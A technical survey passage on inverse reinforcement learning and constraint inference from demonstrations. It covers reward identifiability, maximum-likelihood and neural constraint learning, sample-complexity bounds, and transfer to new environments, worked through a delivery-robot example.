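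Most of the data sources are good enough for computing an optimal policy in the environment where the data came from. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that data from a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator are even more informative, because every reward function that fits them ranks all policies in the same order. This holds only if the demonstrator actually follows the assumed model, a condition Skalse and Abate call unrealistic.

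Data from an optimal demonstrator guarantee only that the best policies under the learned reward are right. That may not be enough in practice, because reinforcement learning often stops short of the best policy. A robot that has learned only that the medium route is best might settle for the schoolyard when the long route was the better second choice.

### Changing the discount or the environment

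Two reward functions with the same optimal policy in training can have different ones when the discount factor changes. If γ falls from 0.9 to 0.8 in the pharmacy example, the pharmacy trip is still better under the original rewards, at 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2 against 5 for the direct trip. Under the shaped rewards, the pharmacy trip is worth only −7 + 0.8 × 14 = 4.2, so the robot drives straight to the clinic. A smaller change in γ has the same effect if the potential is more extreme. Skalse and Abate prove that data that cannot rule out shaping can never guarantee the right optimal policy under a different discount factor, as long as the agent's actions affect what happens next.

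Redistribution causes the corresponding problem when the environment changes. Skalse and Abate use a slippery grid in which an agent that tries to go right is equally likely to land directly to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function might give 1 for each landing place, while another might give −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so no behavior on the slippery grid distinguishes them. On a dry grid the agent always lands directly to the right, so the move is worth 1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

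Theorem 4.2 in the paper by Skalse and colleagues generalizes this. Let τ₁ be the transition probabilities in training and τ₂ those in use. For any true reward function, and any choice of a number L(s, a) for each state and action, there is a reward function that has the same average rewards as the true one under τ₁, but whose average reward under τ₂ is exactly L(s, a) wherever τ₁ and τ₂ differ. A learner that sees only behavior from training cannot rule this function out, so its learned reward could be anything for those states and actions.

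The proof solves two equations for each state and action. Suppose a step lands where the robot intended 90% of the time in training and 91% in use, and the true reward is 1 wherever it lands. To make the average −5 in use, let x be the learned reward for landing as intended and y the reward for missing:

0.90x + 0.10y = 1 and 0.91x + 0.09y = −5.

The solution is x = −59 and y = 541. A solution always exists when the probabilities differ, but a small difference requires extreme rewards. If the learner restricts rewards to between −10 and 10, the average for this step can be wrong by at most about 0.12. The same restriction does not help on the dry grid, where rewards of −1 and 2 were enough to reverse the robot's preference.

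All of this depends on rewards that vary with the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, the learner has nothing to redistribute, and the theorem no longer applies. That assumption is reasonable for a rule about an action, such as "Do not steer toward the pond," but less so for a rule about an outcome, such as "Do not end up in the pond," because the average penalty for the same steering changes when the ice melts. Shaping can also remain under this assumption, as it does in the pharmacy example.

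These worst cases show that a bad reward function can fit the data, not that a learner will choose it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes a report of "great success" in using inferred rewards to guide self-driving vehicles in unfamiliar environments. The demonstrations alone do not guarantee such success, so it has to come partly from the learner's assumptions, such as a preference for simple rewards or a good choice of features.

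### Combining sources

Skalse and colleagues prove that when each of two kinds of feedback can distinguish some reward functions that the other cannot, combining them leaves strictly less ambiguity about the reward than using either alone. This is why one label on the long route was enough to settle the part of the robot's rule that a perfect demonstration did not determine.

Many pairs of sources do not complement each other in this way. For instance, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy demonstrations leave the same ambiguity in a fixed environment, so adding one to the other doesn't help. Changing the environment can help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, resolve the ambiguity for demonstrators who choose with maximum-entropy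 noise. In the pharmacy example, observing the person's choice once with γ = 0.8 would distinguish the original rewards from the shaped ones. Blocking or opening a road is easier than getting a person to adopt a new discount factor. Amin and Singh prove that a few experiments are enough if the learner can design the environments freely. If it has to choose from a fixed list, picking the most informative environment at each step comes close to the best possible selection.

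Another option is to add absolute judgments to comparisons. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models the reward of each reply from a language model as normally distributed, with average r and standard deviation s. Comparisons alone cannot determine r and s, because adding the same amount to every r, or multiplying every r and s by the same positive factor, does not change the comparison results. Given unlimited judgments and the right noise model, both numbers can be determined for every reply from how often it exceeds two fixed thresholds. For example, if a reply exceeds a threshold of 0 in 84% of judgments and a threshold of 1 in 50%, then r must be 1, since half the judgments fall on either side of it, and s must also be 1, since 84% of a normal distribution lies above the point one standard deviation below its average.

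## Inferring constraints from demonstrations

Even unlimited demonstrations leave the reward ambiguous, so most methods for inferring constraints assume the reward is known. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes this assumption as a way to make the constraint identifiable. If a skilled demonstrator passes up a route with a higher reward, a constraint must forbid that route.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay turned this reasoning into a method in 2018, as Scobee and Sastry (2019) describe in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The learner generates routes that earn more reward than the demonstrated one, and infers that each of them contains something forbidden while the demonstrated route contains nothing forbidden. Suppose the short route crosses a footbridge, the schoolyard and a car park. One trip along the medium route then shows that at least one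 of the three is off limits, but not which one. A later trip that uses the footbridge shows that the footbridge is allowed. Many sets of forbidden places usually fit these inferences, so Scobee and Sastry rank the sets by how probable they make the demonstrations.

### The most likely constraint

Let ξ be a trajectory, R(ξ) its total reward, and C a set of forbidden states and actions. Scobee and Sastry assume that the demonstrator follows ξ with probability

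P(ξ | C) = e^R(ξ) / Z(C) if ξ obeys C, and 0 otherwise.

Z(C) is the sum of e^R(ξ) over all trajectories that C allows, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The demonstrator is more likely to take trajectories with higher reward, but sometimes takes worse ones. The formula is exact only when actions have predictable results, and later methods in the survey by Liu and colleagues extend it to random environments.

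The probability of several independent demonstrations is the product of their separate probabilities. If C forbids any demonstrated trajectory, the product is 0. Otherwise, the product rises as Z(C) falls, because the rewards of the demonstrated trajectories are fixed. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that allows every demonstration and forbids as much as possible of what an unconstrained demonstrator would probably have done.

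Taken literally, this rule forbids everything that nobody has demonstrated. Every extra ban lowers Z(C) or leaves it unchanged, so no needless ban ever counts against a constraint. Scobee and Sastry consider restricting the candidates to a library of plausible constraints, or penalizing large ones. They settle on adding one small constraint at a time, where each candidate forbids a single state, a single action, or a single feature such as "on grass". The algorithm has four steps:

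1. For each candidate, calculate how often a demonstrator who obeys only the constraints found so far would violate it.
2. Discard any candidate that a demonstration violates.
3. Add the remaining candidate with the highest violation probability.
4. Recalculate and repeat until the next addition barely improves the fit.

Finding the best combination directly is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. The greedy method is guaranteed, after i additions, to have removed at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ of the probability that the best combination of i candidates would remove. This is 75% for two constraints, 70% for three, and never below 63%. The guarantee covers only how well the constraints explain the behavior, so they may not be the real ones.

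The algorithm stops adding constraints when the next one would reduce the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence by no more than a threshold, which Scobee and Sastry set at 0.1 for their main results. The KL divergence measures how far the predicted distribution of trajectories is from the observed one.

### How many demonstrations the robot needs

Suppose the robot's reward now depends only on distance, so that the short, medium and long routes earn −2, −4 and −6. Every demonstration follows the medium route. Before the first demonstration, the learner assigns equal probability to the short route being forbidden or allowed.

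The probability of a medium trip is e⁻⁴ / (e⁻² + e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶), or 11.7%, if all three routes are open, and e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶), or 88.1%, if the short route is forbidden. Each medium trip therefore multiplies the odds that the short route is forbidden by 88.1/11.7, or about 7.5. After two medium trips the odds are 56 to 1, well above a target of 20 to 1.

Suppose the learner already knows that the short route is forbidden and again starts from even odds, this time on whether the long route is forbidden too. The probability of a trip by the medium route is 88.1% if the long route is open and 100% if it is forbidden. Each such trip therefore multiplies the odds of a ban by only 1.135, and the learner needs 24 trips to reach 20 to 1. If the long route is much longer and earns −10, each trip multiplies the odds by 1.0025, and the learner needs about 1,210 trips.

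| Possible ban | Chance that a driver free to use the route takes it | Demonstrations for 20:1 odds |
|---|---|---|
| Short route, reward −2 | 87% | 2 |
| Long route, reward −6, short route excluded | 12% | 24 |
| Long route, reward −10, short route excluded | 0.25% | About 1,210 |

The general formula follows from the middle column. Let p be the chance that a driver who may use a route takes it. Banning the route raises the probability of every other choice by a factor of 1/(1 − p), so n trips that avoid the route multiply the odds of a ban by 1/(1 − p)ⁿ. Reaching odds of K to 1 takes

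n = ln K / (−ln(1 − p)),

which is about (ln K)/p when p is small. For K = 20 this is 3/p, much like the rule of three for clean checks, because in both cases the evidence is the absence of something that should happen with probability p. Once a route is unattractive, each further point of lost reward divides p by about 2.7. The number of demonstrations therefore grows exponentially as the temptation to use the route shrinks.

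A more consistent demonstrator makes this worse. If the driver responds twice as strongly to differences in reward, one trip is enough for the short route, but the long route at −6 takes about 165 trips instead of 24. With a perfect driver, as in the original example, no number of trips is enough.

The KL stopping rule does not depend on the number of demonstrations. Banning the short route reduces the divergence by 2.02, and banning the long route at −6 then reduces it by another 0.13. Both reductions exceed the 0.1 threshold, so the algorithm would ban both routes after a single medium trip, even though the odds that the long one is forbidden are only 1.14 to 1.

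Multiplying the reduction in divergence by the number of demonstrations gives the logarithm of the factor by which the odds change. At a threshold of 0.1, a constraint therefore needs odds of 2.7 to 1 to be accepted with 10 demonstrations, but about 22,000 to 1 with 100. These odds somewhat overstate the evidence for a constraint, because the algorithm picks the best of many candidates.

### Tests on a grid and with people

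Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a 9-by-9 grid, where simulated agents traveled from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right and preferred short paths. With 100 demonstrations, the algorithm identified a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states. It never identified a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Agents heading right along the bottom of the grid would almost never make that move anyway, so its absence from the demonstrations was little evidence of a ban.

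They also varied the number of demonstrations and the threshold, averaging each result over 10 sets of demonstrations. More demonstrations and higher thresholds both reduced the share of inferred constraints that were false. With fewer than 10 demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predicted behavior matched the data closely even though many of the inferred constraints were false. A close fit to a few demonstrations is therefore poor evidence that the learner has inferred the right constraints.

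In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into one-foot squares. They first learned a reward function from people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm then detected an obstacle in the middle. It missed some of the obstacle's squares, although the ones it found made the rest unlikely to matter, and it wrongly added three others. A lower threshold might have filled in the missing squares but also added more false ones.

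### Continuous spaces

Checking every state and action separately is impossible when positions and speeds vary continuously. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) replaces the list of banned states and actions with a neural network that scores each state-action pair from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (allowed). The score of a trajectory is the product of the scores of its steps.

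Training alternates between two steps. First, an agent learns to earn as much reward as it can under the current scores. Then the network is updated to raise the scores of what the expert does in the demonstrations and lower the scores of what the agent does. When the agent and expert behave alike, these adjustments cancel out. A penalty on low scores, rather than the greedy method's stopping rule, discourages unnecessary bans. The process uses a lot of simulated experience but no additional demonstrations.

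In one test, an agent was supposed to drive around a track collecting rewards, but it could collect more by stepping back and forth on one tile. The method learned a constraint against this from an expert's laps. It also reached expert-level performance with two simulated robots that had to stay out of a region behind them. One of these robots had a 113-dimensional state, and Anwar and colleagues applied its constraint to a simple point-shaped robot and to a copy of the original robot with two disabled legs. Both performed at expert level. Two comparison methods also prevented all violations, but they forbade so much that the robots earned less reward than robots trained without any constraint.

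The transfer depended partly on a human choice. For the point-shaped robot, Anwar and colleagues trained the network only on horizontal position because the two robots had little else in common. This ruled out explanations based on the first robot's legs or speed, which the demonstrations would otherwise have had to eliminate.

### Reporting uncertainty

A single score of 0.9 could reflect ten demonstrations or a thousand. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) instead use a Bayesian method that learns a probability distribution over each score. They compared it with a version of the neural-network method on five simulated robot tasks and two highway-driving tasks. The Bayesian method violated constraints less often on six of the seven tasks, but its violation rates still ranged from 0% to 59%.

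*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the distribution to decide whether there are enough demonstrations. The user chooses a confidence level, such as 90%, and the learner uses a score low enough that the true score should exceed it with that probability. Suppose the evidence for a trajectory amounts to eight safe examples and no unsafe ones. Under the paper's Beta distribution, the average score is 0.90, but the learner can be 90% confident only that the true score is above 0.77. With 98 safe examples, the lower limit rises to 0.98.

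The constraint is strict when there are few demonstrations and relaxes as more are added. The user trains a policy under the current constraint and checks its reward. If the reward is too low, they can collect more demonstrations or accept less confidence. On a simulated walking robot with confidence set at 80%, the violation rate was below 20% with 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations, and the reward rose with the number of demonstrations. A higher target reward also required more demonstrations.

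The confidence level is not a guarantee. In the tests at 70% confidence, one of the five simulated robots still violated its constraint more than 30% of the time. A neural network estimates the equivalent number of safe and unsafe examples, and its estimates can be wrong. The confidence level also applies to the learned constraint rather than to the violation rate. If there is a 20% chance that the learned constraint is too loose, a robot that follows it might violate the true constraint on every trip or on none.

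### Choosing which demonstrations to request

Uncertainty estimates can also show which demonstration would be most useful to request. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024), which infers constraints from preferences between groups of demonstrations, suggests this as a next step. The formula for the robot shows that a good request is for a delivery where the uncertain route would earn more than the alternative. If a delivery starts from a place where the long route earns −2 and the medium one −4, two medium trips are enough to conclude that the long route is forbidden, instead of 24. If the long route is allowed, the driver will probably take it on the first trip, which settles the question.

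*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* applies this idea to obstacles in continuous space. The learner looks for points where a demonstrated path touches an unseen boundary, which it recognizes because the path could otherwise have been smoother or shorter. It uses these points to build a statistical model of the boundary and to identify where that model is most uncertain. It then picks a start and a goal on either side of an uncertain section, so that the best path between them has to bend around it.

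The experiments compared the active method with choosing starts and goals at random. For three obstacles and a simulated wheeled vehicle, the active method correctly classified 99.96%, 100% and 99.56% of 2,500 test points, compared with 97.88%, 99.12% and 94.92% for the random method. For the third obstacle, the active method made less than a tenth as many errors. In another test, accuracy rose only from 96.92% to 97.62%. An optimizer with a known objective generated the demonstrations in these simulations. People would bend around obstacles less precisely, making it harder to tell where their paths touched a boundary.

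### When more demonstrations do not help

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, an algorithm that does not recover the constraint. It estimates the value of each action from both task rewards and safety. In states unlike those in the demonstrations, it adds a penalty and caps an action's estimated value at that of a similar demonstrated state. The agent can still explore, but it has less incentive to seek high rewards in unfamiliar states.

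A person controlled simulated robots by keyboard to give 40 demonstrations for each of four tasks. The table lists the average reward, then the average safety cost (lower is better).

| Task | No constraint | SafeQIL | Bayesian method from Liu and colleagues' benchmark | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal past hazards | 27.5 / 49 | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 58.8 / 392 | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 | 24.3 / 0 |
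| Press buttons | 19.5 / 299 | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object | 1.5 / 245 | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL reduced safety costs on all four tasks, but the human had none and earned more reward on three of them. Forty demonstrations worked best for the boundary, a single simple region that the agent has a strong incentive to leave. They were far from enough for the tasks that involved scattered hazards or handling objects.

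Papadopoulos and Vouros then used two, four and eight times as many demonstrations on two of the tasks. Results generally got worse, both for SafeQIL and for the methods that infer constraints. Papadopoulos and Vouros suggest that the demonstrator's strategy drifted over several days of recording, so the larger datasets contained different actions for nearly identical situations. They did not test this explanation separately. If it is right, the formula for the robot fails here because it assumes that the demonstrator chose actions in the same way in every demonstration. A learner could allow for several strategies, but it would then need enough demonstrations of each.

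### Known rewards and clean data

The inference also fails if the learner has the wrong reward. Suppose the driver dislikes the traffic on the short route and values that route at −7, while the learner still assumes −2. Without any ban, the driver takes the medium route 84% of the time and the short one only 4%. The first two trips are both on the medium route with probability 71%, and the learner then gives odds of 56 to 1 in favor of a ban that does not exist. More medium trips strengthen the mistake until the driver happens to take the short route.

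In their experiment with volunteers, Scobee and Sastry avoided this problem by first recording people in the empty room, which took additional demonstrations. This works when the obstacle is new, but nobody can observe how drivers would behave without a rule that has always been there. Some methods in the survey by Liu and colleagues learn the reward and the constraint together, which brings back the ambiguity that knowing the reward was meant to remove.

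The other main assumption is that no demonstration breaks the rule. In the original method, a single trip through the schoolyard rules out the ban, even after a thousand trips around it. Allowing for occasional lapses makes the inference less fragile. If the learner assumes that a driver who knows the rule still breaks it on 1% of trips, one short trip cancels the evidence from slightly more than two medium ones. Four medium trips and one short trip then leave odds of 35 to 1 in favor of the ban. But the learner has to know roughly how often people lapse, and a high rate would be hard to distinguish from a soft constraint.

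The benchmark by Liu and colleagues includes tests in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations contained violations. The learned policies broke the constraint more often as that share rose. The neural-network version of the maximum-likelihood method was the most robust, but it too did much worse at 80%.

In the benchmark's standard tests, a program with access to the true constraint removed every demonstration that violated it. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues prepared the data for their simulated robots in the same way. With human demonstrators and an unknown rule, a person would have to check each demonstration, so counting only the 100 clean demonstrations in a dataset would omit at least 100 safety labels.

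## Sample bounds for constraint inference and transfer to new environments

The demonstration counts for the delivery robot depended on the learner knowing where each route leads and how the driver chooses between routes. In an unfamiliar environment, the learner has to estimate both, and a mistake in either can make it miss a real constraint or infer a false one. Theorists have worked out how many observations are enough to keep these mistakes small, and under what conditions the inferred constraint still works in a new environment.

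### The feasible cost set

In *Provably Efficient Exploration*, Yue and colleagues start from the reward advantage of an action, Adv(s, a). This is the extra total reward from taking action a once in state s and then following the expert, compared with following the expert throughout. In the robot example, the expert is the driver, who takes the medium route and earns 9. The short route earns 10, so its advantage is 1, and the long route earns 7, so its advantage is −2.

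The feasible set contains only the smallest constraints that explain the expert's behavior. For a hard constraint, each action's cost then depends on which of three cases the action falls into.

| Action | Robot's example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The expert takes it | Medium route | 0 |
| The expert never takes it, and it has a positive advantage | Short route | Above 0 |
| The expert never takes it, and it has no advantage | Long route | 0, by convention |

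The first two cases follow the earlier methods' reasoning that whatever the expert does is allowed and any better option they pass up is forbidden. Any positive cost is enough to forbid an action, since the budget is zero. An unused action with no advantage could have any cost without affecting the expert's behavior, and Yue and colleagues set it to 0 only because they want the smallest constraint. A zero in the learned cost function can therefore mean either that the expert took the action or that they had no reason to.

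Yue and colleagues treat ties inconsistently. Their informal explanation counts an unused path as a violation if it earns exactly as much as the expert's path, but their formal definition leaves such a path unconstrained.

For a soft constraint, the theory implies that a tempting action must lead to a higher total expected cost than the expert's own choice, because an expert who passes up reward must already have used the whole budget. With some budget left, they could have taken the tempting action occasionally and earned more reward. But the theory also requires the expert to be deterministic, which excludes the robot with a budget of 0.05, whose best policy crosses the schoolyard at random on 5% of trips. When an expert mixes actions like this, the learner can infer only the average cost of those actions.

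### How estimation errors become cost errors

Suppose the short route earns 12 in light traffic and 7 in heavy traffic, and that traffic is light 60% of the time. The short route then averages 10, so a driver who always takes the medium route must be avoiding something. If the learner has seen only a few days of traffic and estimates that it is light 30% of the time, it calculates an average of 8.5 instead. Reward alone then explains why the driver takes the medium route, so the learner misses the ban.

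Avoiding this mistake requires the estimate to stay above 40%, where the two routes tie. By Hoeffding's inequality, 47 observations of the traffic are enough for 95% confidence. If traffic is light only 42% of the time, the short route's advantage is 0.1 instead of 1, and about 100 times as many observations are needed (4,612). A traffic record could supply all of these observations, so none has to come from the driver.

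Yue and colleagues prove a general version. For any cost function c in the true feasible set, the estimated set contains a cost function ĉ with

|c − ĉ| ≤ γ |(P − P̂)Vᶜ| + |Adv − Adv̂| ζ.

P contains the true transition probabilities, and a hat marks an estimate. Vᶜ is the expert's total expected cost from each state. For a hard constraint it is 0, so the first term disappears. The factor ζ converts advantages into costs. It is at most C_max/Adv_min, where C_max is the largest possible cost of one step and Adv_min is the smallest nonzero absolute advantage. A small Adv_min magnifies every error, as it did with the traffic.

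The error in the advantage comes from errors in the estimated transitions and the estimated expert policy. The effects of both grow with the horizon, because a small mistake about each step affects the value of everything that follows. At γ = 0.9, the bound multiplies the transition error by 18 and the policy error by 17.1.

### Two ways to explore

Earlier methods usually assumed that the learner could query any state directly. A robot in a real environment has to reach a state before it can learn anything there, so Yue and colleagues propose two algorithms for choosing which states to visit.

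The first, BEAR (Bounded Error Aggregate Reduction), keeps an upper limit on the cost error for each state and action. The limit shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of visits. BEAR treats these limits as rewards and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find a policy that maximizes the total uncertainty of the states and actions it visits. It follows that policy for a few episodes, updates its estimates and repeats. It stops when the largest remaining limit, divided by 1 − γ, is below the target accuracy. Its sample bound has the same form as the one for a learner that can query any state, so having to reach states by acting in the environment doesn't worsen the guarantee much.

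BEAR explores parts of the environment that no sensible policy would visit. PCSE (Policy-Constrained Strategic Exploration) considers only policies that might still turn out to be optimal, those with an estimated cost within an allowance and a high enough estimated reward. Visits are most useful where rewards are high, because the constraints that affect behavior lie there. PCSE's bound is never worse than BEAR's in order of magnitude, and it can be better when the budget is tight or when bad actions have much higher costs than good ones.

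On four grid maps, Yue and colleagues compared the two algorithms with random exploration and three other standard strategies. All six eventually reached similar performance, but PCSE needed the fewest samples. The sample count does not reflect the risk of exploration, since the agent has to take a forbidden action to find out where it leads, and PCSE's initial cost allowance is wide enough to permit every policy. These algorithms are therefore safer to run in a simulator than in places where a forbidden action could hurt people.

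### Learning a cost or correcting the reward

Methods that learn a constraint explicitly usually solve three nested problems. They choose a cost function c, set a multiplier λ that weighs cost against the reward r, and find the best policy for r − λc. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth pointed out in 2024 that λ and c appear only as a product, so a learner can infer that product as a single correction to the reward. This turns the task into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, provided the set of candidate corrections is a convex cone, meaning that adding two candidates or multiplying one by a positive number gives another candidate. *Understanding Constraint Inference*, by Yue and colleagues, calls this simpler method inverse reward correction and reports that it did at least as well in Hugessen and colleagues' experiments.

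Yue and colleagues then derived how many samples are enough for each method when the learner queries every state and action equally often. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bounds are

reward correction: n ≤ 4γ² R_max² S A / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

cost function: n ≤ γ² σ² S A / ((1 − γ)⁶ ε²).

S is the number of states, A the number of actions and R_max the largest reward for one step. The accuracy ε applies to total discounted reward or cost, so the error allowed per step is only (1 − γ)ε. The remaining symbol, σ, is proportional to

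C_max (R_max(3 + γ)/Adv_min + 1 − γ),

which again contains the smallest nonzero advantage. The cost bound has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ)², or 100 at γ = 0.9. Yue and colleagues trace it to the need to estimate reward advantages, which tell the learner where a cost is required.

Take a 9-by-9 grid with 8 possible moves, which gives S = 81 and A = 8, and let R_max = 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. The correction bound is

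4 × 0.81 × 81 × 8 / (0.1⁴ × 0.1²) ≈ 2.1 billion samples,

or about 3.2 million for each state and action. The cost bound also requires a value for Adv_min. With C_max = 1 and Adv_min = 0.1, it comes to about 200 trillion. Scobee and Sastry identified most of the constraints on a grid of the same size from 100 demonstrations, but their learner knew how the grid worked and did not have to recover the whole feasible set.

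### How much of this is human work

A sample in these bounds is again an environment query that also shows the expert's action, but a person needs to supply almost none of those actions. When the learner knows that the expert is deterministic, one answer in each of the 81 states reveals the entire policy, which takes a person under 15 minutes at ten seconds per answer. At the same speed, supplying the action for all 2.1 billion samples would take about 2,900 working years. The other samples can come from a simulator, and the learner needs none of them if the engineers already have an accurate model of the transitions.

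The two formulas are also only upper bounds. Each gives a number of samples that is enough for a particular algorithm under a particular analysis, and a better analysis might lower either one. Comparing them therefore does not prove that learning a cost function is harder than correcting a reward. Yue and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reward correction has the lower sample complexity. Its faster convergence in their grid tests supports this conclusion, as does a further test on a simulated two-legged robot.

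Proving that a problem is hard requires a lower bound, which no algorithm can beat. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli proved one in 2023 for estimating the feasible set of reward functions, in tasks with a fixed number of steps and a model that the learner can query anywhere. This is the nearest result, but it doesn't cover constraints or discounted tasks that continue forever. In *Provably Efficient Exploration*, Yue and colleagues leave lower bounds for constraint inference to future work.

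Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound that does count demonstrations. They reverse the usual problem, so that the constraint is known and the reward is not. The learner also knows the environment, and the reward is a weighted sum of d features, where the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy scores within ε of the expert under the expert's own objective if the number of demonstrations is at least

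N = (32R²/ε²) ln(2d/δ),

where R is the largest value of any feature. The size of the environment does not appear in the formula. For R = 1, d = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learner needs 19,173 demonstrations, each 42 steps long when γ = 0.9.

This ε is an average per step, so an error of 0.1 in total discounted reward corresponds to ε = 0.01. That raises the number of demonstrations to 1.9 million, each 64 steps long, or about 120 million steps in total. This is far below 2.1 billion, but here a person has to perform every step. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow a demonstrator who acts partly at random, so the learner has to estimate how often that person takes each action. One answer per state is enough only if the demonstrator always takes the same action there.

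### Why a reward correction can fail after a move

Yue and colleagues give a small example in which an agent must reach a goal at the far end of a two-column grid. The straight path crosses a forbidden cell, and a detour through the other column avoids it. The learner sees the expert take the detour and infers a correction of −3 for the forbidden cell. In the new environment, the goal is worth twice as much, and movement along parts of the grid is less reliable. The table gives the values where the two paths separate, with γ = 0.7.

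| | Original environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at the goal | 10 | 20 |
| Straight path, before the correction | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| Detour | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Penalty needed to prevent a violation | More than 2.5 | More than 5.8 |
| Straight path with the learned penalty of 3 | 1.9 | 6.8 |

In the new environment, the agent therefore crosses the forbidden cell, just as the delivery robot with a penalty cut through the schoolyard after the roadworks. A hard constraint would still rule out that path.

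For hard constraints, Yue and colleagues prove a guarantee that covers the overlap of the two critical regions, which contains every action with a positive advantage over the expert's behavior in both environments. The guarantee does not extend outside this overlap, because of the convention in the third case. Even if the person also forbids the long route, its learned cost is 0, so the robot will take it once the medium route closes.

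Soft constraints transfer less reliably. In one grid test, Yue and colleagues raised the reward at the goal from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.2. The reward correction was safe up to 1.4 and unsafe from 1.6, while the learned cost function was safe throughout. Changes in how the environment behaves are more dangerous for the learned cost function. Suppose entering a cell has a true cost of 1 and the budget, after adjusting for discounting, is 0.8. A learned cost of 0.85 explains the expert's detour just as well, since it also exceeds the budget. If attempts to enter the cell succeed only 90% of the time in the new environment, the true expected cost of an attempt is 0.9, still over budget. But the expected cost under the learned function is 0.765, which is within the budget, so the agent tries to enter.

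Yue and colleagues tested this with a two-legged robot that had to stay out of a region behind it. After the learner had inferred either a correction or a cost function, they increased all rewards by 10% and added a little noise to the robot's observations. With these small changes, the correction no longer prevented violations, while the cost function worked better. They used only one robot and three random seeds, so the result supports the theory but doesn't show how common such failures are.

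Yue and colleagues give a separate guarantee that a transferred cost function leads to nearly optimal as well as safe behavior. The guarantee requires the true constraint to be the same in both environments, the transition probabilities to be similar, and every policy to visit every permitted state with some minimum probability. The last condition is hard to satisfy in a large environment.

### When a constraint hides the reward

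All of these methods assume that the learner knows the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that a constraint interferes with learning the reward from the same demonstrations, even when the constraint is known. Suppose a driver values a shortcut at 2 more than the alternative but may use it on at most 75% of trips. If the driver chooses with maximum-entropy noise, they would take the shortcut on 88% of trips without the limit, so with the limit they take it on exactly 75%.

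A learner that ignores the limit infers an advantage of ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.1. A learner that accounts for the limit can conclude only that the advantage is at least 1.1, since the driver would behave the same if the advantage were 2 or 200. No number of further demonstrations would narrow this range. If someone then lifts the limit, the learner could predict anything from a 75% to an almost 100% chance that the driver takes the shortcut.

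Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this happens whenever behavior is exactly at a limit. Maximum-entropy demonstrations normally determine the reward up to potential shaping. When a limit is active, the learner can also add any positive multiple of the limited cost to the reward without changing the behavior. They also show that the learned reward can be trusted after the limits change and the transition probabilities shift slightly only if the demonstrations determine it up to a constant.

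One way to identify the reward exactly is to restrict the candidate rewards in advance. If the reward depends on a few known features, and no combination of them looks like potential shaping or like the safety cost, the demonstrations determine it exactly. Engineers can check this condition before collecting any data if they know the transition probabilities. If the features are wrong, however, the learner will infer the wrong reward with high confidence.

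Observing experts who share a reward in different environments can also help identify that reward, as Cao and colleagues proposed. Yue and colleagues summarize 2022 work by Rolland and colleagues on the same setting. With S states, potential shaping can change the reward in S independent directions without changing the expert's policy. These directions depend on the environment, but they always allow adding a constant to every reward. Two experts therefore determine the reward up to a constant if constant shifts are the only changes that both environments allow, which is the case when the two sets of directions together span 2S − 1 dimensions (161 for the 81-state grid).

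In the shortcut example, the useful second expert would be a driver whose limit is high enough not to matter.

### Constraints that include the demonstrator's brakes

Suppose the robot is heading for the schoolyard gate at 2 meters per second, with no room to turn, and its brakes can slow it by at most 1 meter per second each second. Its stopping distance is v²/(2a), or 2 meters. When it is 1 meter from the gate, it is still outside the schoolyard but can no longer avoid entering.

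Control engineers distinguish the failure set, here the schoolyard, from the backward reachable tube, which contains every state from which failure is unavoidable. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that safe demonstrations cannot distinguish the two. An expert who never enters the schoolyard is never in the tube, because anyone in the tube will eventually enter the schoolyard. Anyone who avoids the tube also avoids the schoolyard, because the tube includes it. The same policies are therefore optimal under both constraints.

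They also show that, of the two, a learner will find the tube under ideal conditions. A common method trains a classifier to separate the states an unconstrained agent visits from those the expert visits. If the expert acts randomly enough to reach every state that is still safe, the only states the expert never visits are those in the tube. With unlimited data and a perfect solver, the classifier marks exactly these states as forbidden.

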